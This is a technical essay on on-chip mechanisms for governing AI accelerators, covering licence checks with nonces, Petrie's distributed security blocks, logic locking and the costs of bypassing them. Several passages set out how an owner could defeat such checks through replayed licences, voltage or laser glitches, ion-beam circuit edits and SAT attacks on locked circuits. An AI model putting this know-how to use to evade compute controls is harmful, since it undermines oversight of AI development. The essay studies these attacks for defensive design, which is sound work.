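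A system that refuses chips only temporarily can still catch repeated failures. Rajaraman and colleagues also flag any chip that fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 rounds. In the replay, this test flagged all 20 chips whose owners were relaying the signal through 100 kilometres of extra fibre, and none of the honest chips. Someone can then investigate a flagged chip before anyone decides to disable it.

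Sabotage is another reason to prefer temporary refusal. *Provably safe systems* (2023) observes that fuses can stop an adversary from taking over hardware but may also enable denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable for its owner. A false trigger that set the fuses in 100,000 accelerators, at $30,000 each, would destroy $3 billion of equipment. If a saboteur instead blocked the accelerators' licences for a week, the owner would lose one week of the hardware's three-year useful life, worth about $19 million.

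An outage is temporary only if someone can still issue licences. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed all the signing keys would permanently disable every chip that needs them. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. For network failures, he suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection or send new licences by satellite or on a storage device.

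Permanent refusal discourages attacks better than temporary refusal. If refusal is temporary, an owner who fails to bypass the gate can try again on the same chip. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts on each of 100,000 chips would free about 65,000. If a failed attempt destroyed the chip, the owner would free only about 10,000. In practice, retries may help less than this, because a method that fails once may keep failing. For permanent refusal to work, the die would have to recognise the attack and set its fuses in time, and a capable owner would try to disable the fuses first.

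Permanent loss also matters to an owner who is still in the agreement, because a failed attempt destroys a chip that could have kept doing permitted work. Suppose a chip is worth $30,000 without restrictions and $20,000 with them, and an attempt costs $1,000. If failure leaves the chip intact, the attempt pays when its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If failure destroys the chip, that chance must be above 70 per cent. For an owner who has left the agreement and can no longer get licences, destroying the chip doesn't change whether a single attempt pays, because the chip is worthless after a failure either way.

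The two kinds of refusal can be combined. Petrie and colleagues would block work that fails a check but leave the chip undamaged, and would disable the chip permanently only when the enclosure detects tampering. A hole in the enclosure rarely has an innocent explanation, whereas a licence often expires because of something harmless, such as a network fault.

A tamper response could also erase something the die needs instead of setting a fuse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions deleting a key without which the chip cannot start. If the die keeps that key in memory that needs constant power, as a security module does, the response needs no stored energy. A battery would have to preserve the key during ordinary power cuts. If the battery failed, a manufacturer with a copy of the key could restore the chip under inspection, which would be impossible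 if fuses had been set.

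## The key check: the least a die must do to depend on a module

A default-off chip stays off until it receives permission, and its owner controls every wire through which permission could arrive. The permission must therefore be something the owner can neither produce nor reuse. One way to find the smallest sufficient check is to start with a very weak one and strengthen it only where an owner could defeat it.

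### From an enable pin to a repeated check

The weakest check is an enable pin, a contact that must carry a voltage before the die starts. On the approved board, the module supplies this voltage. On a new board, the owner connects the pin to the power supply.

The die could instead store a 256-bit password, which is harder to guess, and stay idle until the module sends it. But the password travels over a wire on the owner's board, so the owner can record it during a normal start and program a new board to repeat it. If every chip has its own password, the owner has to make one recording per chip, which is easy to automate. Encrypting the password doesn't help, because the owner can record and repeat the encrypted version.

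A digital signature prevents forgery. The die holds a public key and starts only when it receives a validly signed message, such as "chip 4,711 may run". But the same message works every time, so the owner can still record it and replay it. An expiry date would solve this only if the die had a reliable source for the date. A die cannot keep time without power, so when it restarts it has to take the date from the board, where the owner can set any date.

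A nonce makes recordings useless, because the die requires a signature on a new number each time it starts. But a die that checks only at start-up will run until it loses power. The government in the opening example could start all its accelerators on its last day in the agreement and keep them on. Data centres have batteries and generators to prevent power cuts, and restarting a program doesn't require switching off the chip, so many of the accelerators could work for months.

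The die must therefore repeat the check while it works. Each licence allows a limited number of operations, and when they run out, the die stops until it receives a signature on a new nonce. An owner without access to new licences cannot forge one, reuse an old one or keep the chip running without one. The argument's premise about secrets is then false, so replacing the board or the package no longer helps the owner.

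### What has to be in the die

The repeated check needs five parts, all in the die. The table shows what the owner could do if each part were on the board instead.

| Part | What it does | What the owner could do if it were outside the die |
|---|---|---|
| A public key or a paired secret | Determines whose licences count | Put in another key and sign licences with it |
| A source of nonces | Makes each request new | Repeat a nonce for which there is already a licence |
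| A signature verifier | Checks the licence against the nonce and the key | Report every licence as valid |
| An allowance counter | Tracks how much permitted work is left | Reset the counter or stop it from counting |
| A switch on logic the chip needs | Stops the chip when the allowance reaches zero | Remove the switch |

The switch must control something that the chip needs and that nobody can supply from outside. A switch on the PCIe connection alone, for example, would still let the chip receive data over NVLink.

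Everything else can stay outside the die. The owner can carry nonces and licences between the chip and the authority by any route, including by hand. Petrie treats even the circuits that collect nonces from different parts of the chip as untrusted. An owner who altered a nonce or a licence on the way would only get a licence that doesn't work.

### One of Petrie's security blocks

Petrie's off-switch consists of small circuits called security blocks, each containing all five parts. He would put thousands of them on every die so that cutting out one would not disable the off-switch, but a single block is enough to show how the check works.

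At power-up, the block's allowance is zero, so its logic can't run without a licence. A ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with slightly irregular timing, produces random bits. Petrie cites a design with only 70 transistors. The block combines 128 of these bits into a nonce and sends it out. The owner passes the nonce to the authority, which signs it and sends back a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry and, if it is valid, adds to the allowance.

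The logic can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a routing switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the switch stops, data no longer reaches the correct part of the chip and the whole computation fails.

The verifier takes up almost all of the block's area. Petrie uses ECDSA, a common signature method based on elliptic curves, and allows about 9,000 gates for it. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would add about 0.5 per cent to the H100's transistor count.

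The gate count comes from the 8,958-gate processor in *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011). The processor takes 285,000 clock cycles for the main step of the calculation, and checking a signature takes roughly two such steps. That is about 0.6 milliseconds at a billion cycles per second, which hardly matters for a licence that lasts for hours.

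The strength of the key matters more. Wenger and Hutter's processor uses a 163-bit curve, which an attacker could break in very roughly 2⁸⁰ steps. A criminal gang could not come close to doing that, but a state might find it worthwhile, because one public key might protect every chip of a model. Stronger curves need larger circuits. Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber (2010) needed 11,686 gates and 1.377 million cycles for a 192-bit curve, and designers now usually choose 256 bits. If a 256-bit verifier took 20,000 gates, 10,000 blocks would use 1 per cent of the H100's transistors. Petrie's conclusion that the blocks are small therefore holds with a stronger key.

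### How an owner could attack the nonce

An owner could keep old licences and hope that a block generates one of their nonces again. Petrie estimates the odds for a million chips with a thousand blocks each, every block using two licences a day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion past licences, although he prints a total ten times higher. The chance that a new nonce matches one of them is about 10⁻²⁶, rather than the 10⁻²⁵ his total would give. Even if all billion blocks generated a million nonces a second for a year, the chance of any match would be about 1 in 3,000.

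Interfering with the random numbers is more promising. Suppose the owner could disturb the oscillators so that only 30 of the 128 bits varied, leaving about a billion possible nonces. A fleet of 100,000 chips, again with a thousand blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, would collect 200 million licences daily. After a week, the owner would have licences for almost three quarters of the possible nonces. Petrie proposes combining several random sources, so that the output stays unpredictable as long as one of them does.

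Another solution is to form each nonce without randomness, from the block's serial number and a count of the licences it has used. The block stores this count in antifuses. Daily licences for five years would use 1,825 antifuses, so Petrie allows 2,000. If the owner withholds the high voltage needed to set an antifuse, the count stays the same and the last licence works again. The block would therefore have to confirm that it had set the new antifuse before adding to the allowance.

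### What an owner can do with seized chips

To move an accelerator to another board, the owner has to disconnect it from power, and this resets the allowance to zero. The rework might succeed perfectly, with every joint sound, and still produce a chip that does nothing. A government that has left the agreement would do better to leave its chips where they are, keep them powered and use up the remaining allowance. The most work it can get from them is

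W = N × R × T

where N is the number of chips, R is the peak rate of each chip and T is the operating time that the allowance still covers. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's peak rate as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The table applies the formula to 100,000 of these chips.

| Operating time left on each chip | Most operations the fleet can perform |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
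| 1 week | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |

Real training runs fall well short of the peak rate, so these are upper limits. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the example cap from earlier, would take a fleet of 100,000 chips at least 5.8 days and a fleet of a million at least 14 hours. Larger fleets therefore need shorter licences. This conflicts with Petrie's advice to issue licences that last for days, so that chips keep working during a network failure.

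The owner could also save up allowances before leaving. Because the counter tracks work, an idle chip uses none of its allowance even while powered, and each new licence adds more. The interim flexHEG report by Petrie and colleagues mentions this risk for any device that counts clock cycles, and suggests requiring reports of chip use. Capping the counter would be simpler and would not depend on honest reports. A new licence could then refill the allowance only up to the cap, say 12 hours of work.

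### Public keys, shared keys and shared secrets

Petrie prefers public-key signatures because the die then holds no secret that an owner could extract. The main long-term danger is that a quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one if the designers used ordinary elliptic curves. Petrie therefore suggests adding some blocks with quantum-resistant signatures and some that work differently.

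One alternative is symmetric cryptography, in which the die and the authority hold the same secret key. The block sends a nonce, the authority encrypts it with the shared key, and the block does the same calculation and compares the results. Petrie proposes 256-bit keys, stored in antifuses, and the standard AES cipher, which is not vulnerable to the known quantum attack on elliptic curves. But an owner who reads the key from the die can license that block forever, so each block needs its own key. The authority must also keep a copy of every key. For a million chips with a thousand blocks each, the list would take up 32 gigabytes, which a thief could copy onto a memory stick.

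Petrie's figure of 20 square micrometres for an AES circuit in a 40-nanometre process cannot be right, because that area has room for a few dozen gates at most. He cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). Zhang and colleagues report that their circuit is at least 55 per cent smaller than the best earlier design with similar protection. But even a very compact AES circuit without such protection takes up about 1,800 square micrometres in that process. A protected one needs around 6,000 gates, or 24,000 transistors. Ten thousand protected circuits would use about 0.3 per cent of the H100's transistors, so symmetric blocks are still small enough to be practical despite the error.

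Petrie's other alternative uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 random bits, and the authority keeps a copy. The nonce names 50 positions, and the licence consists of the bits at those positions. Each licence reveals some of the stored bits, so Petrie would issue them monthly and expects to need about 100 over five years. In the worst case, 100 licences would reveal 5,000 bits. The owner would then know about half of any licence and have to guess the other 25 bits. At one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ possibilities would take about a year.

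That estimate assumes an average nonce, but some nonces select mostly bits the owner already knows. If the owner guesses once per new nonce, each of the 50 bits has a 50 per cent chance of being known and, if unknown, a 50 per cent chance of being guessed correctly. The chance of success is then (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million, so the owner would need about three weeks at one try a second. But random licences overlap, so 100 of them would reveal only about 39 per cent of the secret, which lengthens the search to around two years. Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits would raise this to more than a thousand years.

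The drawback is space. With the 65-nanometre antifuse cells described earlier, a thousand blocks of 10,000 bits would take up 40 square millimetres, or about 5 per cent of a die the size of the H100's. More advanced cells may be smaller, but this variant seems better suited to only a few blocks per chip, as insurance in case someone breaks the cryptography.

### Pairing a die with its module

In Petrie's scheme, a remote authority issues the licences and the chip needs no module. To make the die depend on a module, designers can put the signing key inside the module, so that the chip runs only while the module signs its licences. Petrie and colleagues mention this cryptographic pairing as an exception to the risk of diversion.

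The simplest key check would give every module the same private key and every die the matching public key. An owner who extracted the key from one module could then unlock every chip. If each module has its own key, extracting it unlocks only one accelerator. But a factory prints the same circuit on every die, so a key that differs from die to die has to be written into antifuses afterward. Petrie hardwires the public key to avoid this step, because someone might write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. An owner who could write the key would pair the die with their own module.

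A design can combine the two approaches. The hardwired key belongs to the authority, which signs a certificate pairing one module with one die. The die checks the certificate and from then on accepts licences from that module. If the module breaks, the authority can sign a certificate for a replacement, and the die would need a permanent count of replacements so that it rejects the old module. A die without a certificate stays idle, so it is useless to a thief who diverts it before pairing. This is only an outline, and secure pairing remains an open research question.

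An owner who leaves the agreement still has the paired module, and the chip would keep working if the module kept signing licences. The module must therefore also stop signing them when it no longer receives permission from outside, and its enclosure must protect the private key.

Protecting the key is much easier than protecting the accelerator. Hardware security modules already erase their keys when someone opens them, and here that is enough, because the accelerator cannot run without the key. The enclosure doesn't have to destroy a chip or let 700 watts of heat through. A false alarm means replacing the module and its certificate, not a $30,000 accelerator. The best certified enclosures have a good record, which is directly relevant to protecting a key, though it was weak evidence for an enclosure that destroys chips. A state may still be able to open them, but if each accelerator depends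 on a separate key, it would have to extract 10,000 keys to free 10,000 accelerators.

### Permission without supervision

A key check makes the module's permission necessary, but it does not ensure that the module is next to the chip or can observe the chip's work. A licence is only a string of bits, and the die cannot check how it arrived. The owner could put the module in another room and connect it to the accelerator with a cable that carries only nonces and licences. If the owner also gave the module false data showing a harmless workload, it would keep signing licences.

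A time limit on the reply could keep the module close. Signals travel about 20 centimetres per nanosecond in a cable, so a module that answers within 100 nanoseconds can be at most 10 metres away. An elliptic-curve signature takes far too long for this, so the timed exchange would need a faster calculation with a shared key. But however close the module is, it can still have the wrong wires connected to it.

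None of this matters if the agreement only governs whether chips may run. If it limits what they may run, the module needs access to the real code and data, and the die can ensure this by rejecting any input the module has not authenticated.

To authenticate data, the module and the die first agree on a secret session key. The module then divides the data into frames and uses the key to compute a short tag for each one. The die repeats the calculation and discards any frame with a wrong tag. Each frame also carries a number, so the owner cannot resend old frames or change their order. An owner who replaces the network card or the whole board can still send data to the die, but the die will ignore everything that didn't pass through the module.

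### The cost of authenticated inputs

Petrie and colleagues describe a flexHEG interlock that stops the accelerator from executing instructions that the secure processor has not marked as permitted. For the gate to be binding, the mark has to be a cryptographic tag and the die has to check it. Otherwise, the owner can bypass the interlock by altering the board. If the die checks the tag, the interlock remains the only path into the accelerator on any board.

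Petrie and Aarne's overhead estimates for an H100 (3 per cent for NVLink, 11 per cent for memory and 0.5 per cent for PCIe) assume that full protection takes about 75 operations per byte, of which 50 are for encryption and 25 for authentication. The share of the chip's computing power is then

share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

For PCIe, their printed formula uses the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the result matches the PCIe bandwidth they state elsewhere.

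A gate needs authentication but not secrecy, so about a third of this work could be enough, or roughly 1 per cent for NVLink, 4 per cent for memory and 0.2 per cent for PCIe. Dedicated circuits would reduce the overhead further. The H100 already has such circuits for PCIe, where they protect customers' data.

The die could also check only a random sample of frames, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for an interlock that lacks the power to process everything. If it checked 1 per cent of frames and stopped at the first wrong tag, an owner who inserted 1,000 false frames would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going undetected. At one kilobyte each, those frames would hold only a megabyte of data, a tiny amount for a large training run.

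Which traffic the die must authenticate depends on what the owner can rebuild. If the owner can replace only the board, the die only needs to authenticate PCIe and NVLink traffic. An owner who can rebuild the package could also attach altered memory stacks to deliver unapproved code. To prevent this, the die would also have to authenticate its memory traffic, which raises the estimate for full protection from about 4 to 15 per cent. The die would also need to detect old data, because an altered stack could return an earlier version of a file with its genuine tag.

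### Authenticated inputs in Graphcore's GC200

A commercial AI chip already contains most of the circuitry for such checks. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes ITX, security extensions that Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore built into Graphcore's GC200 processor. ITX is meant to let customers train models on a rented chip without trusting the company that operates the computer.

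The GC200 has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory on the die. Four encryption circuits sit between the PCIe connection and the cores. In the chip's trusted mode, each core requests its program in one-kilobyte blocks. The encryption circuits decrypt each block and check its tag before it reaches the core's memory. A small start-up program then confirms that the blocks are in the right order. In the full design, it also computes a fingerprint of the whole program and compares it with the one the customers approved, though the prototype did not yet do this. Training data passes through the same circuits.

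The extensions take up less than 1 per cent of the chip and required no changes to its cores. Vaswani and colleagues trained three image-recognition models with and without the protection. The largest took 1,123 seconds with it and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3 per cent. The overhead for the smallest was 58 per cent, but almost all of it came from one-time steps such as setting up the trusted mode, which would hardly matter in a training run that lasts weeks. The test used a single chip at reduced speed, so it doesn't show how much authentication would slow down a large cluster.

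ITX is not a gate, however, because its trusted mode is optional. A reset returns the chip to normal mode, in which it accepts unencrypted programs from anyone. The reset first erases the customers' data, which protects them, but an owner can still run a forbidden program by staying in normal mode. To turn ITX into a gate, the manufacturer would have to remove normal mode.

The chip would also have to control who provides the keys. In the prototype, a separate security chip on the board loads them into the encryption circuits. An owner who replaced the security chip could load any keys, and Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could interfere with its connection to the encryption circuits. They propose moving the security chip's functions onto the main die in a later generation. The links between GC200 chips had no encryption either, which would give an owner another way to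 bring in data.

Even with these changes, the die can guarantee only that nothing bypasses the module. A valid tag would show that the module had passed the data on, but not that its decision was correct. A program can treat its data as instructions, so a module that checks programs but not data might approve a harmless-looking program that runs a forbidden one. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator in a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so the modules have to combine their observations.

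Authenticated inputs don't replace the allowance, because without an allowance, a chip that has loaded an approved program could keep running it indefinitely. The last two rows of the table therefore add to the licence check.

| Aim | The least the die must do |
|---|---|
| Let owners prove that they complied in the past | Nothing, as long as the module and its enclosure are intact |
| Make chips useless if someone diverts them before a module is fitted | Stay locked until it receives a code that is unique to that die |
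| Stop chips once the owner can no longer get licences | Verify a signed licence for a fresh nonce, count down an allowance and switch off essential logic at zero |
| Limit the work that an owner can get from chips that stay powered | Cap the allowance |
| Make each chip depend on one particular module | Accept licences only from the module that holds the matching key |
| Decide what chips run, when owners can rebuild the board | Accept only authenticated code and data at every external connection, with no mode that skips the check |
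| Decide what chips run, when owners can also rebuild the package | Authenticate data from memory too, and detect outdated copies |

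## Where on the die the check must sit

Once the die checks signatures, an owner who cannot get licences no longer gains anything from a new board or package and has to change how the die itself behaves. How hard that is depends less on the cryptography than on where the designers put the check and how many copies they include.

### Getting past a single check

Suppose the die's only licence check controls just the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in training. The owner could rewrite programs to use the chip's ordinary arithmetic units instead. On an H100, these handle 16-bit numbers at roughly an eighth of the matrix units' speed. At that speed, 100,000 accelerators would still do the work of about 12,500 unrestricted ones, which is more than Petrie's threshold of 10,000.

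The owner could also disturb the check at the moment it decides. A glitch, such as a brief change in the supply voltage or a laser pulse, can make a circuit produce a wrong result, so that the die accepts a licence it was about to reject. Kévin Courdesses used a laser to glitch the RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi microcontroller that has glitch detectors. Larger chips seem to be harder targets. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) reports that invasive attacks of this kind have worked on simpler systems, but public evidence shows little success against phone processors. These attacks can also destroy the chip. Most attempts fail, but an owner facing a single check can automate them. At one try a second and a 1 per cent chance of success, the average wait is under two minutes.

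A circuit edit is slower but permanent. A focused ion beam machine can cut a wire inside the die or add a new one, and an edit that fixed the check's output at "valid" would let that chip run without licences. The same survey ranks ion-beam methods as the most expensive kind of fault attack.

Glitches and edits both succeed without breaking the signature, because the verifier outputs its decision as one bit, and that bit controls the switch that stops the chip. An owner who can set that bit doesn't need to forge a signature, however strong the cryptography is.

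### Thousands of small checks

Petrie proposes spreading thousands of his security blocks across the die, each controlling a small operation the chip needs. To use the chip, an owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging those operations.

Ten thousand blocks would need only about 0.5 per cent of the H100's transistors. Sending out the nonces also takes little data. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip for some 600 blocks. Ten thousand blocks would need 160 kilobytes.

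Spreading the blocks out also stops an owner from freeing a whole chip with a little work. The H100 has 132 processing cores, so 10,000 blocks would be about 76 per core. An owner who defeated all 76 in one core would gain less than 1 per cent of the chip's computing power, and would still need to defeat any blocks on the routes the cores share. Chips can work with some cores switched off, so the owner doesn't need to defeat every block, but the work grows with the computing power recovered.

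A laser affects only one small area at a time, which favours the designer. If each block takes 100 one-second tries, 10,000 blocks take more than 11 days. If a licence covers 12 hours of work, the owner would then have to start again after those 12 hours.

A disturbance in the supply voltage is more dangerous because it reaches the whole die at once. If each disturbance had a 1 per cent chance of fooling any given block, and a fooled block kept its allowance, then after 1,000 disturbances fewer than one block in 10,000 would still be locked, on average. Having many blocks therefore gives little protection if the owner can accumulate successes. Petrie suggests randomising when each block makes its check and adding glitch detectors that reset the allowance. If every disturbance also had a 50 per cent chance of triggering each block's detector, only about 2 per cent of the blocks would hold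 an allowance at any moment, and the chip would stay useless.

Anything else that all the blocks share needs the same care. Chips contain test circuits that let the factory read and set internal registers. If those circuits could reach the allowance counters, the owner might refill thousands of them with one command. A flaw in the block's design would also appear in every copy, so Petrie would mix several designs on one chip. He also suggests placing some blocks in the logic layers of memory stacks, but these are outside the die, so an owner who could rebuild the package could leave them out.

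Petrie's design is a proposal, with no working silicon reported. Baker and colleagues write that much of verification technology in general has "yet to be built or stress-tested", and they list on-chip tamper-proofing as an open research problem. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical design and acknowledges that faulty ones could stop legitimate work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one failure. Manufacturers already tolerate defects by switching off damaged cores, but a failed block on a shared route could disable much more than one core.

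### Showing that every path is covered

Even ten thousand blocks don't help if the owner can find a route that avoids them. Petrie calls for an audit of the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for computation and data. He doesn't say how to do the audit, but the task resembles a standard problem about road networks.

A graph can represent the chip, with each circuit as a node and each connection as an edge. An edge has a weight of one if a block controls that connection and zero otherwise. A computer can then search for the path with the lowest total weight that enters the chip, passes through an arithmetic unit and leaves again. If the total is zero, some work can get through without a licence. If it is three, the owner has to defeat at least three blocks to open a path.

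An unchecked path is useful to an unlicensed owner only if it can carry enough work, so auditors should also calculate how much work a chip could do with every checked path blocked. An unchecked path in just one of an H100's 132 cores would leave an unlicensed chip with less than 1 per cent of its capacity, and 100,000 such chips would do the work of about 760. But designers draw one core and copy it, so a mistake in one is likely to be in all of them, and the same gap in all 132 cores could make most of the chip's capacity usable without a licence.

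The calculation is only as accurate as its description of the chip, so auditors have to include test modes, repair circuits and the small management processors. Any of these might carry data along a route that normal programs never use.

Auditing the design doesn't prove that the factory built it. To check that, inspectors have to take sample chips apart. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the layers of a whole chip from the back so that microscopes can record the structures inside. Baker and colleagues list comparing such a scan with the design's source code as another open problem.

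### Metering and logic locking

Chip designers have long studied how to make a chip depend on a key from outside, usually to stop a factory from making more chips than ordered and selling the extras. Early methods, known as passive hardware metering, gave each chip a unique identity so that the designer could recognise unauthorised copies.

*Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) describes a scheme in which every new chip starts locked. A chip's control logic moves through a fixed set of states, and the scheme adds more. In the paper's example, 27 states are added to the original five. Tiny manufacturing differences determine which state each chip starts in, and a real design would have so many added states that the chip would almost always start in one of them. The factory reads out that state and sends it to the designer,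 who alone knows the sequence of inputs that leads from there to normal operation. Some of the added states are "black holes" with no way out, which the designer can use to disable a chip remotely.

In a later paper, *Active Control and Digital Rights Management of Integrated Circuit IP Cores*, Alkabani and Koushanfar gave each functional core of a chip its own lock, so that the owner of the core's design could switch that core on or off. This resembles Petrie's later distributed blocks, although its purpose was to let several companies each control their own part of a chip.

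*EPIC* (2008) introduced what engineers now call logic locking. The designer inserts extra gates on chosen wires inside the circuit, each connected to one bit of a key. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the opposite. The circuit works as intended with the right key but produces wrong outputs with a wrong one. The designer loads the key into memory after manufacture. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) explains that the scheme assumes nobody can read this memory.

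An attacker may be able to find the key without reading it. In *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (2015), Subramanyan, Ray and Malik assumed an attacker who has the locked circuit's plan and one working chip. Their program looks for an input for which different keys give different outputs, tries it on the working chip, and discards every key that would give the wrong output. It repeats this until all the remaining keys give the same outputs. A 64-bit key has about 18 billion billion possible values, but if each input eliminated half of those left, 64 inputs would be enough. They tested six published locking methods, found all of them vulnerable, and unlocked 418 of 441 circuits.

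*HOST 2015 paper and code online*, a post announcing the work, attributes the locks' weakness to the cost of hardware. A standard cipher such as AES would have taken up too much of the chip, so designers invented simpler "home-made" schemes. The attack still succeeded on some circuits whose area the lock had increased by 50 per cent.

After the attack, according to *LockForge* (2025), designers turned from scrambling outputs as much as possible to building structures that are hard for such solving programs. But most schemes come without a reference implementation, which makes them difficult to test independently. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting Logic Encryption* that attackers have since challenged most schemes, and that attacks needing no working chip now dominate. Some of these infer the key from the circuit's structure. In a simple lock, an XOR gate reveals a key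 bit of 0 and an XNOR gate reveals a 1, and machine learning can often recover this connection even after design software has rearranged the gates. One attack reached 100 per cent accuracy on a recent scheme that uses a different kind of gate.

*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) also reports that existing attacks broke leading schemes with little computation, and predicts that any scheme not based on proven cryptography will eventually fail. It presents a replacement, as Karn and colleagues do, so both teams have an interest in showing that the older schemes are weak. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) adds support for the general conclusion, warning that a longer key does not necessarily make a lock proportionally stronger.

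### Why checking a signature is different

A locked circuit needs its key to compute, so each correct output of a working chip reveals something about the key. A die that verifies signatures contains only a public key. Its owner can know the position of every transistor and try as many false licences as the chip allows, but each refusal shows only that one licence was false. To make a valid licence, the owner would have to break the signature method, which cryptographers have tested far more thoroughly than any custom circuit-locking scheme.

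The old objection that a verifier adds too much circuitry also matters less for accelerators. A 9,000-gate verifier would be negligible on an H100, though it would have been a large addition to many of the circuits on which researchers tested logic locking.

Metering is also vulnerable to replay, because a chip that powers up in the same state each time can be unlocked with the same sequence each time. This did not matter to designers who wanted to be paid for each chip and did not intend to disable it later.

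Logic locking does have one physical advantage. Its key bits act at many points in the circuit, so there may be no single wire that carries a "valid" signal. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* says that a lock is not robust if someone can recognise its protective logic and neutralise it without the key, and a lone signature verifier fails that test. Petrie's blocks combine strong cryptography with many points of control. Solving programs cannot find a valid licence for them, so their security against a well-equipped owner depends largely on the difficulty of physical attacks such as circuit edits.

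### How hard it is to edit a modern die

People who work on chip security disagree about whether an owner could edit every accelerator in a data centre. Those who think it infeasible point out that an accelerator has more than 15 layers of wiring, and that designers can place checks all over it. The owner would have to alter many of these checks on 10,000 or more chips without damaging the layers above, and the edited chips would then have to run for weeks without further attention.

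The opposing estimate is that an edit costs less than $1,000. University laboratories rent ion-beam machines for $100 to $350 an hour, and a single change takes less than an hour. Preparing one chip takes about a day, so staff time could push the total somewhat above $1,000. An owner could also reach the transistors from the back of the die, where wiring usually doesn't block access.

The low cost figure and the claim of infeasibility could both be right, because they partly concern different tasks. The low figure is for one edit on one chip, which would be enough to defeat a single check. The claim of infeasibility is about making many edits on each of thousands of chips.

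Engineering papers support the low figure for single edits on fairly modern chips. Petrie argues that the most common machines cannot resolve the features of chips below 7 nanometres, but process names are brands and do not give the size of the wires. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) says that the company has edited 7-nanometre chips for customers, in hours and for "hundreds or thousands of dollars", and that it can repeat a successful edit on hundreds of samples. EAG sells this service, so it has a reason to sound confident, but *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) also presents an edit from the back of a 7-nanometre chip, and its tests found only minor changes in the components' electrical behaviour. *Defense-in-Depth* adds that the back of a chip has little or no protection.

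TSMC makes the H100 on a version of its 5-nanometre process, though some discussions of the problem assume a 3-nanometre one. The chip's finest wires repeat roughly every 30 nanometres, compared with about 40 on a 7-nanometre chip. In 2020, EAG said the smallest hole its equipment could make was 100 nanometres wide, or about three wires side by side. It could work on finer chips only where it found a spot with enough clearance. Designers of a lock can try to leave no such spot, which is why Petrie advises putting the security transistors directly beside the logic they control. He also recommends several copies of the allowance counter in each block, so that one edit would not free the block.

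EAG's customers also give its engineers the designer's layout files to navigate with, which an owner would lack. The results depend heavily on the operator's skill. A state might steal the files or work out the layout by taking chips apart, and it would have to do this only once for each chip model.

Newer chips could be harder to edit because some manufacturers are moving the power wiring to the back of the die, where it covers the transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Nears Production* reports that Intel was increasing yields on its first such process and that TSMC planned to introduce one for high-performance chips in 2026. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* explains that power wiring on the back blocks the optical view of the transistors, while more than ten layers of wiring on the front leave little room for an ion beam.

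However, manufacturers need access to their own chips to find faults. Intel built a test chip with power wiring on the back, planted bugs in it, and reported "acceptable debug times". Its engineers' methods might also help an owner. Experts have predicted the end of circuit editing before. EAG notes that many thought it impossible below 20 nanometres. Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh (2016), in *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit*, described shrinking features as a constant challenge but thought finer beams might revive the technique.

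### The cost per chip

An owner who wants a fleet back cares about the price of each working accelerator. The model used for board and package rework can be adapted to edits. Let n be the number of edits a chip needs, p the chance that each one leaves the chip working, k the cost of an edit and c₀ the cost of preparing the chip. If the accelerator is worth V, then

gain per chip = pⁿV − c₀ − nk

Learning the layout and developing the edits is an additional cost, spread over the whole fleet. In the table, V is $30,000 and preparation costs $800. Each manual edit costs $200 and has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the chip, while each automated edit costs $2 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. All these figures are illustrative.

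| Edits needed per chip | Gain per chip, manual work | Gain per chip, automated work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28,700 | $29,200 |
| 10 | $24,300 | $29,200 |
| 100 | −$9,800 | $29,000 |
| 1,000 | −$200,800 | $26,900 |
| 10,000 | −$2 million | $6,300 |

If the die has only one check, the owner can bypass it for about $1,000 per chip, a fifth of the assumed cost of moving a package to a new board. Even a perfect signature verifier in the silicon could therefore leave the owner a cheaper bypass than moving the package, which it was meant to prevent.

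At this value, manual editing becomes unprofitable well before 100 edits per chip. A state that valued each accelerator at $90,000 would still gain about $12,000 per chip at 100 edits, but almost no chips would survive 1,000. The failure rate matters more than the price. For half the chips to survive 10,000 edits, at most about one edit in 14,000 could fail.

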